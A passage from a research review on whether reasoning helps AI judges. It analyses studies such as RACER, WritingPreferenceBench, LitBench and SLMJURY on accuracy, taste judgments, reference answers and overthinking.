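The third case was a multiple-choice medical question in which option I concerned testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The non-reasoning judge chose the correct candidate, which had answered D. The reasoning judge concluded that the question was mainly about the sense of vibration and that the answer should be I, so it chose the other candidate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a case of reasoning that widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations.

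The tuning-fork example also fits a simpler explanation. The reasoning judge accepted a wrong medical answer as correct, and more thinking does not supply a fact that a model lacks. The non-reasoning judge may have been right by luck, since it gave poor reasons for its choice: the winning candidate was more detailed and gave a single answer. Zhang and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the three patterns and do not count how often each occurs, so the cases only suggest why gains differ between subjects.

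If this account is right, reasoning should help most when the judge can find errors by working through the text, as it can with mathematics and code. It should help less with factual questions, which often can't be checked from the text alone, and with matters of taste, where there may be nothing to work out.

### Larger judges

All the judges in these two studies are small, and it is unclear how the gains change with size. Zhang and colleagues give overall accuracy with reasoning always off and always on:

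| Qwen3 judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The gain is largest for the smallest judge but does not decline steadily as judges get larger. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the mean gain is between 10 and 11 points at every size, although it comes from different categories at different sizes. These figures are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

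These comparisons show that a developer should consider a larger judge before adding reasoning. The 4B judge without reasoning beat the 1.7B judge with it (82.0% to 78.4%), even though the smaller judge used 19 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. But the 4B judge with reasoning beat the 8B judge without it by more than four percentage points.

The 4B judge with thinking already scores 96.1% on RewardBench's Reasoning items, so a frontier judge could show almost no gain there even if thinking helped it greatly on harder items. RewardBench has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its items, and a judge that has memorized an item does not need to reason about it. o3-mini's improvement on JudgeBench at higher effort suggests that reasoning helps more than just small open models, but that result does not include a version with reasoning switched off.

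### Removing the written rationale

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested much larger judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed the prompt instead of using a switch. Their standard prompt asked the judge for a detailed explanation before its verdict, and in a follow-up experiment they told it to give only the verdict.

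The SAGE test suite has no ground-truth labels. It contains 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. One measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the judge fails to prefer the same answer in both orders. The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before a single ranking of the six answers could fit them all. For example, if a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking fits all three verdicts. In the easy version of SAGE, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality.

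Removing the rationale made most judges less consistent on the easy comparisons. On the hard ones, the results varied. Qwen3-30B's consistency measures worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved slightly. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to reason about close comparisons, but top models can judge them without reasoning.

Their own scores do not support that division well. With the rationale in place, DeepSeek-V3 gave unstable verdicts on 46.7% of the hard pairs, compared with 41.3% for Qwen3-30B. By this measure, the supposedly stronger judge was less reliable, and it may have lost little without its rationale because the rationale had helped it little. The experiment also removes only the visible explanation. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, so they may still do so when the prompt asks only for a verdict.

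SAGE measures consistency, so its link to accuracy is indirect. Across the thirteen models in the main test, instability correlated at 0.89 with error rates on labelled questions from RewardBench 2. Instability is therefore a good guide to which judges are more accurate, but a prompt change that affects one judge's consistency may not affect its accuracy in the same way.

Fixing the criteria in advance also reduced inconsistency. Feng and colleagues had each judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Instability fell by 16.1% and the number of contradictions by 11.0%. They take this as evidence that judges otherwise shift their standards from one pair to the next. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to high also helped, but Feng and colleagues describe the benefit of deeper reasoning as minor.

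### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning corrects some verdicts, makes a few wrong and leaves most unchanged, a developer would want to use it only where it helps. In Jayarao and colleagues' Chat Hard results, the 4B judge scored 78.8% with thinking, and at least one of its two modes was right on 82.8% of items. A method that always chose the better mode would therefore score four points higher than thinking every time, and it could skip the reasoning on most items. No real method can reach that figure, because some of the disagreements between modes are random.

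Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a router that decides when a judge should reason. To train it, they ran a judge with and without reasoning on 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used. For a new item, an embedding model turns the question and both candidates into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to set the probability of switching reasoning on. They trained the network to maximise the share of correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a limit C, where 1 is the token use of never reasoning.

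Training enforces the budget by putting a price λ on cost. The network maximises

(chance of a correct verdict) − λ · (cost),

and λ rises when the router overspends and falls when it underspends. Suppose λ is 0.02 and reasoning on some item would add 5 units of cost. The router should then reason only if doing so raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points. The full objective also rewards some randomness in the router's choices, which made training more stable.

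A router trained on one mix of questions may fail on another. To guard against this, RACER trains for the worst case among all mixes within a set distance of the training data. Zhang and colleagues measure distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They show that the worst-case mix has a simple form, which they approximate by giving item i the weight

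exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ) for correctness and exp((cᵢ − c̄)/τ) for cost.

Here rᵢ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, cᵢ is its cost, and r̄ and c̄ are their averages. Wrong verdicts and items with higher costs therefore get more weight. At τ = 1, a wrong verdict has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a right one, and a smaller τ increases the difference.

The router's two protections, extra weight on wrong verdicts and extra weight on items where reasoning uses many tokens, serve different purposes. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the router on questions where reasoning used 11.2 times the baseline's tokens and tested it on questions where it used 4.7 times. Every version stayed within budget, and the version with extra weight on wrong verdicts was the most accurate. In another test, they kept the same test questions but trained the router on safety questions where reasoning used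 only 3.4 times the baseline's tokens. The version with extra weight on token-heavy items was less accurate but reliably stayed within budget. They turned this second protection off for the main benchmark experiments.

A proof shows that the underlying problem has a single best solution and that training approaches it at a steady rate, assuming that any blend of two allowed routing policies is also allowed. A neural network does not generally satisfy that assumption, so the guarantee holds for the practical router only up to an approximation error.

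RACER matched or beat reasoning every time, with about half the compute, on data similar to its training data. Zhang and colleagues give full figures for a pair of Llama-based judges, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the verdicts without reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave those with reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
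| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Random choice, budget of 3 | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, RACER was slightly more accurate than constant reasoning and used 30% less compute. The random router used more compute than RACER and was almost five points less accurate, so the benefit came from choosing the right items to reason about. The two judges are separately trained models rather than one model with a switch, so the 12.6-point gap between never and always reasoning also reflects other differences between them.

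RACER's lead over other routers was narrower. With a budget of 4 and Qwen3 judges, it beat the best of three earlier methods by 0.6 to 1.1 points, averaged over the three benchmarks. Its compute figures count the judge's tokens but leave out the embedding model, which has 4 billion parameters and must process every item. A developer would also need thousands of labelled comparisons to train RACER.

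Zhang and colleagues also tried the much simpler alternative of asking the non-reasoning judge, before each item, whether it needed to reason. It answered yes more than 99% of the time at all three model sizes, so this method used almost as much compute as reasoning on every item.

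## Controlled comparisons on matters of taste

Reasoning helped small judges most where they could find an error by working through the text. Readers can prefer one of two short stories even when neither contains an error. The label then records the readers' choice, and a verdict is correct if it matches that label.

### How disagreement among people limits accuracy

Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. A judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better without knowing which reader supplied the label. More generally, if two randomly chosen readers agree with probability a, accuracy against a single reader's choices can be at most

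½ + √((a − ½)/2).

Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out, which gives a limit of about 89%. The limit can be much lower when the candidates are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories by recent models. Two readers made the same choice only 53.8% of the time, so the limit is about 64%. Human annotators also often disagreed about humour in *HumorGen* (2026), where they were unanimous on 31.7% of 60 pairs.

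Researchers can raise the limit by using the majority choice of several readers or by dropping the pairs that split them. Accuracy then measures how well a judge predicts a consensus, and a single verdict still doesn't show how divided the readers were. The story readers preferred the stories from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in 55.2% of their overall votes. A panel of AI judges scored the GPT-5 or R1 story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs.

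### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to test taste without letting judges succeed by spotting mistakes. Twenty language models responded to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Experts scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three experts favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding difference such as a large gap in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

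The pairs are less closely matched than this description suggests. In the English pairs, the preferred text averages 1,450 words and the rejected one 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Texts with awkward word choice also get a 1 under the scoring guide, so some rejected texts may have plain faults. The two-of-three rule removes few disputed pairs, because when all three experts pick a side, at least two always agree.

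Ying and colleagues found that fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy was only 0.08. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without a reasoning mode, scored 68.7%, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus with thinking and 48.1% for OpenAI's o3 at high effort.

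These comparisons are between different models, and the "standard" group includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which also reason before answering. With only 14 judges, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result shows that using a reasoning model does not guarantee better taste, but it provides little evidence about what reasoning does within one model.

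The benchmark's best result came from RM-R1, a family of reward models trained to reason before scoring. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the three RM-R1 models with that of four reward models that output a number without reasoning.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
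| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Nvidia AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |

The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* credits reasoning reward models in general with 81.8%, but this is the score of one model in one language. The 14B RM-R1 model did no better on English than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason. The reported figures also appear to contain errors. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the discussion gives 62.5% as the score of the best bilingual reward model, which the table contradicts.

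If the 81.8% is right, the limit on accuracy for the English pairs must be at least that high, so disagreement among the experts cannot explain the prompted judges' poor results. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark of varied preferences, found the opposite ranking of model types. On writing, a reward model that outputs a number scored 67.7%, compared with 62.4% for a generative verifier.

### Judges trained on readers' votes

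In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained generative verifiers with and without reasoning on the same preferences. The data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and vote for those they like. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes is labelled the winner. The researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it had not won by being visible for longer. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

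The verifiers that gave a verdict immediately scored 78% on 2,480 test pairs, while those trained on examples from GPT-4.1 to write reasoning first scored 72%. With this many pairs, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The reasoning verifiers improved with size, up to 74%, while the others were about as good at 1B parameters as at 8B.

The weakness may lie in the borrowed reasoning. As a prompted judge, GPT-4.1 scored only 70.2% on the same benchmark, so a verifier that learned to reason like it may also have learned its mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives some support to this idea. The study used LitBench stories but let the judges develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning. A 4B reasoning judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating traces from a larger model and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.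 At all five sizes tested, from 0.6B to 14B, reasoning judges trained this way beat judges trained to give only a verdict.

This gain may not come from reasoning alone, because the verdict-only judges learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning. The labels also came from a 32B judge that Raychev and colleagues had trained on the Reddit votes, not from the votes themselves. That judge agreed with the votes on 79% of the validation pairs, so a smaller judge that matched its labels on 83.2% of those pairs could match the votes on anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

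### Switching reasoning on and off

The cleanest test on a matter of taste comes from Orwig and Beaty (2026). In *How LLMs See Creativity*, they asked three models to rate the creativity of images from 1 to 5, using the same prompt with reasoning on and off. The images were 992 AI-generated pictures, rated by three people, and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches from a collection scored by about 50 people. They measured how closely each model's ratings correlated with the human ones.

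| Model | AI images, off | AI images, on | Sketches, off | Sketches, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.462 | 0.444 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.637 | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.470 |

Reasoning made little difference to Kimi and GLM and lowered Qwen's agreement with people on both sets. Disagreement among the human raters also limits correlation, but it does not explain why reasoning failed to help, because all three models had room to improve. The reported reliability of the AI-image ratings is 0.66, which puts the highest achievable correlation at about 0.81 if that figure describes the raters' average, and higher if it describes a single rater.

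One test on writing did find a gain. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran Qwen3-32B with and without thinking on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.1% to 63.8%, averaged over prompts with and without a rubric. That is a difference of about seven pairs, which chance could easily produce. When the prompt had no rubric, thinking also raised the share of pairs on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts when the two texts were swapped, from 16.0% to 21.3%.

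The same judge's results on other long texts varied widely. Averaged over the prompt types, thinking raised its agreement with experts on one set of research reports from 38.0% to 46.4%, but lowered it from 59.9% to 44.7% on the structure of scientific surveys. Part of that fall could be due to the judge's context window, because the surveys averaged nearly 29,000 tokens each, thinking takes up further space, and Chen and colleagues counted prompts that did not fit as errors. Thinking also lowered accuracy on a checkable task, deciding whether long solutions reached the right answer, from 63.5% to 58.9%. For this judge, the benefit of reasoning did not simply depend on whether a task was checkable.

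Evidence on humour is less direct because the available studies compare different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), judges had to rank human-written comic replies by how funny people found them. GPT-4.1, which does not produce a long reasoning trace, was right 50.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does, was right 51.9%. For everyday helpfulness, the closest on/off result is the small gain Jayarao and colleagues found on ordinary Chat.

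### Why reasoning may help less with taste

One possible explanation is that the judge has nothing to verify. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people agreed that answer A was warmer and answer B more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. Among 21 AI judges, all those that found a difference in warmth or directness agreed with the people about it, but 15 of the 21 preferred A overall. A judge can describe both answers correctly and still lack information about how much weight readers give to each quality.

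This explanation implies only that reasoning won't help, so it doesn't account for the losses in LitBench or in Qwen's image ratings. It is also incomplete if reinforcement learning produces reasoning that predicts preferences well, as Raychev and colleagues' results suggest.

Another possibility is that writing out reasons leads a judge to give too much weight to qualities that are easy to describe. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of human-written stories on 11 qualities. Agreement was modest on elaboration, the only quality with a rank correlation above 0.30, and almost absent on surprise, at 0.01. Elaboration is visible in the text, whereas surprise depends on what the reader expected. Orwig and Beaty's reasoning traces also fit this account, since models tended to rate further above humans when more of the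 trace was about visual quality. Qwen wrote the most about quality and visible content, and its agreement with human ratings fell the most when it reasoned.

Three models are too few to establish that link, and neither study tested whether turning on reasoning shifted ratings towards the qualities named in the traces. Some easily described qualities are also useful for judging. In LitBench, accuracy was 14.8% higher when judges' explanations discussed plot.

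A judge may instead lack training on what people prefer. The clearest evidence comes from LitBench, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1% and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 59.9% when merely prompted, while the best trained verifiers of similar size reached about 78% without reasoning. Training on votes added almost 20 points, far more than any effect of reasoning in the same experiment. Untrained judges also seem to share tastes that differ from people's. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models playing 9,894 rounds of a comic card game agreed with each other much more than with human players. On WritingPreferenceBench's small set of English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. Longer thinking would not correct such a shared preference unless it led the judge to what readers want.

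RM-R1's 81.8% best fits the missing-training explanation, because RM-R1 was trained on preferences and the prompted reasoning judges lacked the same specialised training. Ying and colleagues instead conclude that judging taste may require reasoning as an intermediate step. Their number-only reward models lend that view some support, since they had also learned from preferences but averaged 52.7%. However, those models differ from RM-R1 in their starting models and training data, and one of them, AceMath, was designed for mathematics. Preference training and reasoning together are not enough for a high score either, since the two weaker RM-R1 models had both. Those two started from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so prior skill at reasoning evidently did not raise them to the stronger model's score.

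The RM-R1 result is good evidence against the claim that reasoning is useless on matters of taste, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning or the preference training produced the high score. Separating the two effects would require training the same starting model on the same human preferences by the same method, with and without reasoning. LitBench kept the votes and the starting models the same but supplied reasoning from GPT-4.1. Raychev and colleagues let the judges develop their own reasoning, but also changed the training method and replaced readers' votes with another model's verdicts.

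## Experiments that vary how long a judge thinks

Turning reasoning on or off shows whether some thinking helps a judge, but not how much it needs. A judge overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has reached the right verdict. This is wasteful if the verdict stays right, because the extra tokens take time and money, and harmful if the judge switches to a wrong one.

### Overthinking in models that solve problems

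Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured harmful overthinking in models that answer questions about images. They cut off each reasoning trace after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far, to find when it could first answer correctly. In 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones, the model could have answered correctly partway through but finished with a wrong answer.

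The same measure would exaggerate the problem in a judge with only two possible verdicts. A judge that chose its verdict by coin flip at each of five points in its trace would end up wrong half the time, and in 15 out of 16 of those cases it would have had the right verdict earlier.

Accuracy on difficult problems often rises with thinking length and then levels off or falls, as it did in Ghosal and colleagues' tests. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a 32B DeepSeek model scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The small fall is doubtful, because they used only 60 problems with randomness switched off, so a single problem is worth 1.7 points. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers at each of many points along a reasoning trace.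 Averaged over six models, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at the end of a trace than at its best point. They chose the best point after seeing the results, so some of that gap is luck.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, on whether they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Two models, one strong and one weaker, each answered 32,412 questions, so each judge had 64,824 answers to check at each setting. A program labelled the answers by comparing them with the known solutions.

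The questions came from eight datasets, three on mathematics and two on school science. The other three, which Laddha and colleagues call general reasoning, are HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (deciding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions).

For a quick verdict, the judge had to reply with one word and could use at most ten tokens. For a reasoned verdict, it had to explain its decision first and could use up to 8,192 tokens. Three of the judges always think before answering and would use up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict, so only 13 judges took part in both conditions. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them, in percent, as a simple average over the three datasets in each group.

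| Judge | Mathematics, quick | Mathematics, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | 86.0 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

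Quick verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general questions for 8 of the 13. An overall score can hide these differences. Qwen3-4B scored 87.6% with quick verdicts and 87.8% with reasoned ones over all eight datasets, because the losses from reasoning on mathematics nearly cancelled the gains elsewhere.

Some of the changes on individual datasets were large. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, and from 91.3% to 79.5% on competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, but its quick verdicts there were less accurate than answering "correct" every time, which would have scored about 73%.

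Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that whether reasoning helps depends partly on the judge's ability, although they conclude that it depends on the type of task instead. On mathematics, reasoning helped all five judges whose quick verdicts were less than 90% accurate and hurt all eight whose quick verdicts were more than 94% accurate. On general questions, it helped seven of the eight judges that started below 81%. Of the five that started above 83%, only one improved, by less than a point. If a judge is already right on 96% of items, reasoning can correct at most 4% of its verdicts and could overturn any of the rest.

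### What a supplied reference changes

Reasoning hurt the judge's performance on mathematics in Laddha and colleagues' experiment, whereas Jayarao and colleagues found their largest gains there. The main difference is that Laddha and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer, as a worked solution for mathematics and as the letter of the right option for the other subjects. Both the quick and the reasoned prompt told the judge to compare the candidate's final answer with this reference and to ignore the steps that led to it.

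A reference answer makes mathematics much easier to judge. In the bookstore problem, a judge without one needs reasoning to work out that the books cost $280 before it can reject $115 and $295. A judge with the reference only has to check that neither number is 280, and a long explanation can distract it from that comparison.

According to Laddha and colleagues' error analysis, Qwen2.5-3B's extra mistakes were concentrated on responses with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. While explaining its verdict, the judge followed the candidate's steps, found them plausible and accepted the result, even though the right answer was in the prompt. Laddha and colleagues do not report how many errors fit this description.

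Qwen3-4B gives the closest comparison between the two studies. Thinking raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code by 19 points when it had no reference, but lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 2.6 points when it had one. The tasks also differ in other ways, since the judge picks the better of two answers in the first and decides whether a single answer is right in the second. A direct test would run one judge on the same items with and without a reference, and with and without thinking. Neither study did this, so the explanation fits both results but remains an inference.

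The reference answer also makes the gains on general questions harder to explain. Laddha and colleagues say that WinoGrande rewards reasoning because working out what a pronoun refers to takes several steps, but the judge already had the right option and could skip those steps. It still had to find the candidate's final choice, possibly at the end of a rambling answer, and match it to a letter, and ten tokens may have been too few for that.

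Some of the labels may be wrong as well. The labelling program had to find the candidate's choice in free text, and if it sometimes picked the wrong letter, every good judge would be marked wrong on the same items. That could explain the HellaSwag results, where six of the best judges scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoned verdicts and Phi-4 scored almost the same with quick verdicts. Judges from two different families would be unlikely to get such similar scores by chance. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag demands, but a judge that already has the answer needs little common sense.

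### What else changed between the two settings

The quick and reasoned verdicts differed in more than length. The reasoned prompt asked for an explanation and for the verdict in a different format. For Qwen3 judges, the researchers also turned on the built-in thinking mode and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6. The experiment therefore cannot show that the number of tokens alone caused the difference in results.

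The figure of 8,192 tokens is also a limit, not a measured length. A judge without a thinking mode, such as Qwen2.5-3B, may have stopped after a paragraph or two. Laddha and colleagues estimate that quick verdicts cut costs by a factor of nearly 800, but their estimate assumes that a reasoned verdict uses every token it is allowed and that reading the prompt adds almost nothing to the cost.

Reasoning also made some judges more susceptible to an unhelpful instruction. In a further test, the researchers added a persona to the prompt, such as a strict academic reviewer who penalises missing steps. Penalising missing steps conflicts with the instruction to look only at the final answer. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9% with quick verdicts and from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoned ones. Reasoning made other judges less sensitive to the persona. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy,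 for example, varied by 10.5 points across six personas with quick verdicts but by 6.2 with reasoned ones.

Having judges debate did not help either. Three judges gave reasoned verdicts, then read and criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. None of the seven debates in the main results was more accurate than its best member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. When the three disagreed at first, the others persuaded a judge to abandon the right verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

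Laddha and colleagues recommend quick verdicts for checkable tasks and a judge trained to reason for open-ended scoring. The evidence for the second recommendation is weak. On 80 conversations, ratings from Phi-4-Reasoning had a correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. But against human ratings of 1,600 summaries, Phi-4 did slightly better (0.52 to 0.48). The comparison also does not vary thinking length, since it uses two separately trained models with the same limit of 8,192 tokens.

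### Grading proofs against a reference proof

A judge can easily check a numerical answer against a reference. With a proof, it still has to follow the candidate's argument, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can have almost no lines in common. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) studied this case with problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge was given a problem, a reference proof and a candidate proof, and marked the candidate on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. Grayzel counted a mark of 6 or more as a pass and measured how often the judge and a human expert agreed on whether a proof passed.

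Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the expert on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high settings. It used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at the default setting and about 10,400 at the high setting. The extra reasoning changed ten decisions, and since agreement stayed the same, five of those changes must have been right and five wrong. The cost of grading all 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

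On a different sample of 200 proofs, the agreement of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest effort. The 72% is only slightly better than a judge would get by failing every proof. Most candidate proofs fail, and the numbers of passing proofs in Grayzel's other samples imply that such a judge would have scored 68.5% on this one.

Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model, but the difference in results could also come from the amounts of reasoning tested. GPT-OSS-120B went from very little reasoning to a lot, while Gemini started with thousands of tokens and went to more. Both judges could follow the same pattern, improving quickly at first and then leveling off as they reason more. Testing Gemini with almost no reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

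The 12-point gain for GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to be noise, because its agreement varied by only 4.6 points, from 82.9% to 87.5%, across four repeated runs at the highest effort on the other sample. The gain also shows that thinking can still help a judge that has a reference, depending on how much work the reference leaves to do.

The reference proof still seems to be part of the reason cheap judges do well. As Grayzel notes, Naik and colleagues found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) that cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the most advanced models when they had no reference proof. In Grayzel's study, where judges had one, the best cheap judges did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the pass/fail decision.

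### Varying effort with an identical prompt

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines how judges miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers ran one judge with reasoning effort set to none and then to high, with a limit of 12,000 tokens. They kept the prompt identical to the last character, so neither wording nor verdict format can explain any difference in score. On 151 pairs of notes, the score rose from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% interval of 0.059 to 0.189 for the gain.

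The gain from reasoning varied with the prompt. The prompt in this test came from an automated search, and a plain prompt that asked the judge to score completeness gained a similar amount, 0.101. The researchers' best hand-written prompt scored 0.635 without reasoning and gained only 0.013 with it. Detailed instructions may give a judge some of the guidance it would otherwise work out by reasoning. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the interval for the hand-written prompt's gain, −0.047 to 0.071, includes moderate gains.

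A judge also cannot find an omission just by inspecting the text for a mistake. It has to recall or work out what a complete note would contain and then look for what is missing, so the task can involve reasoning even though it requires no calculation.

### Why two settings are not enough

Each of these experiments reports judge accuracy at only two levels of thinking, too few to show how accuracy changes between them. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus might decline steadily as the budget rises from ten tokens to 8,192, or it might improve up to a few hundred tokens and then fall sharply. Laddha and colleagues leave testing intermediate budgets, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, to future work.

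OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher on JudgeBench at medium effort than at low, and higher still at high effort, though the second gain was smaller. Thinking would be expected to help on JudgeBench, because the questions are difficult and the judge gets no reference answer. The effort labels do not indicate how many tokens the judge used, and accuracy could still decline beyond the highest setting.

Guan and colleagues' method would give a much finer curve if someone applied it to judges. The experimenter would generate one long trace, cut it at many points and sample several verdicts from each cut. The share of correct verdicts at each cut would estimate p, the per-item success probability, at that point in the judge's thinking. This would show which items the judge settles early, which ones need thousands of tokens, and which ones it gets right at first and then gets wrong. The method would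 still share a weakness of budget forcing, because a judge interrupted at some point may do worse than one that stops there on its own.

The same measurements can also show how much a good stopping rule could help. Guan and colleagues compared three ways of controlling thinking. The first decides before the model starts whether it should think at all, as Zhang and colleagues' router does for judges. The second sets a token limit for each question, and the third decides when to stop while the model is thinking. With perfect hindsight, the second method's best possible accuracy for a given number of tokens was always at least as high as the first's, and the third's was at least as high as the second's. This is largely because each method has more freedom than the one before it. All the public methods they tested fell short of these limits.

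### Higher accuracy but lower recall

More thinking can make a judge more accurate but less useful when false alarms must be rare. For example, a company that uses a judge to detect harmful answers may insist that it flag only a very small share of harmless ones, because harmless answers are usually far more common. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that in detecting safety problems and hallucinations (statements a model has made up), reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce recall, the share of actual problems flagged, at such low false-alarm rates.

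An invented example shows how this can happen. A judge scores 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers between 0 and 1 for how likely each is to be harmful, and the company flags every answer above a threshold. Without reasoning, the judge is often unsure and uses the middle of the scale. With reasoning, it reaches a firm conclusion every time, even on answers it would otherwise have been unsure about.

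| Score | Harmful, no reasoning | Harmless, no reasoning | Harmful, with reasoning | Harmless, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 500 | 10 | 900 | 50 |
| About 0.6 | 300 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Near 0 | 200 | 800 | 100 | 950 |

With a threshold of 0.5, reasoning raises accuracy from 80% to 92.5% and recall from 80% to 90%, and it lowers the false alarm rate from 20% to 5%.

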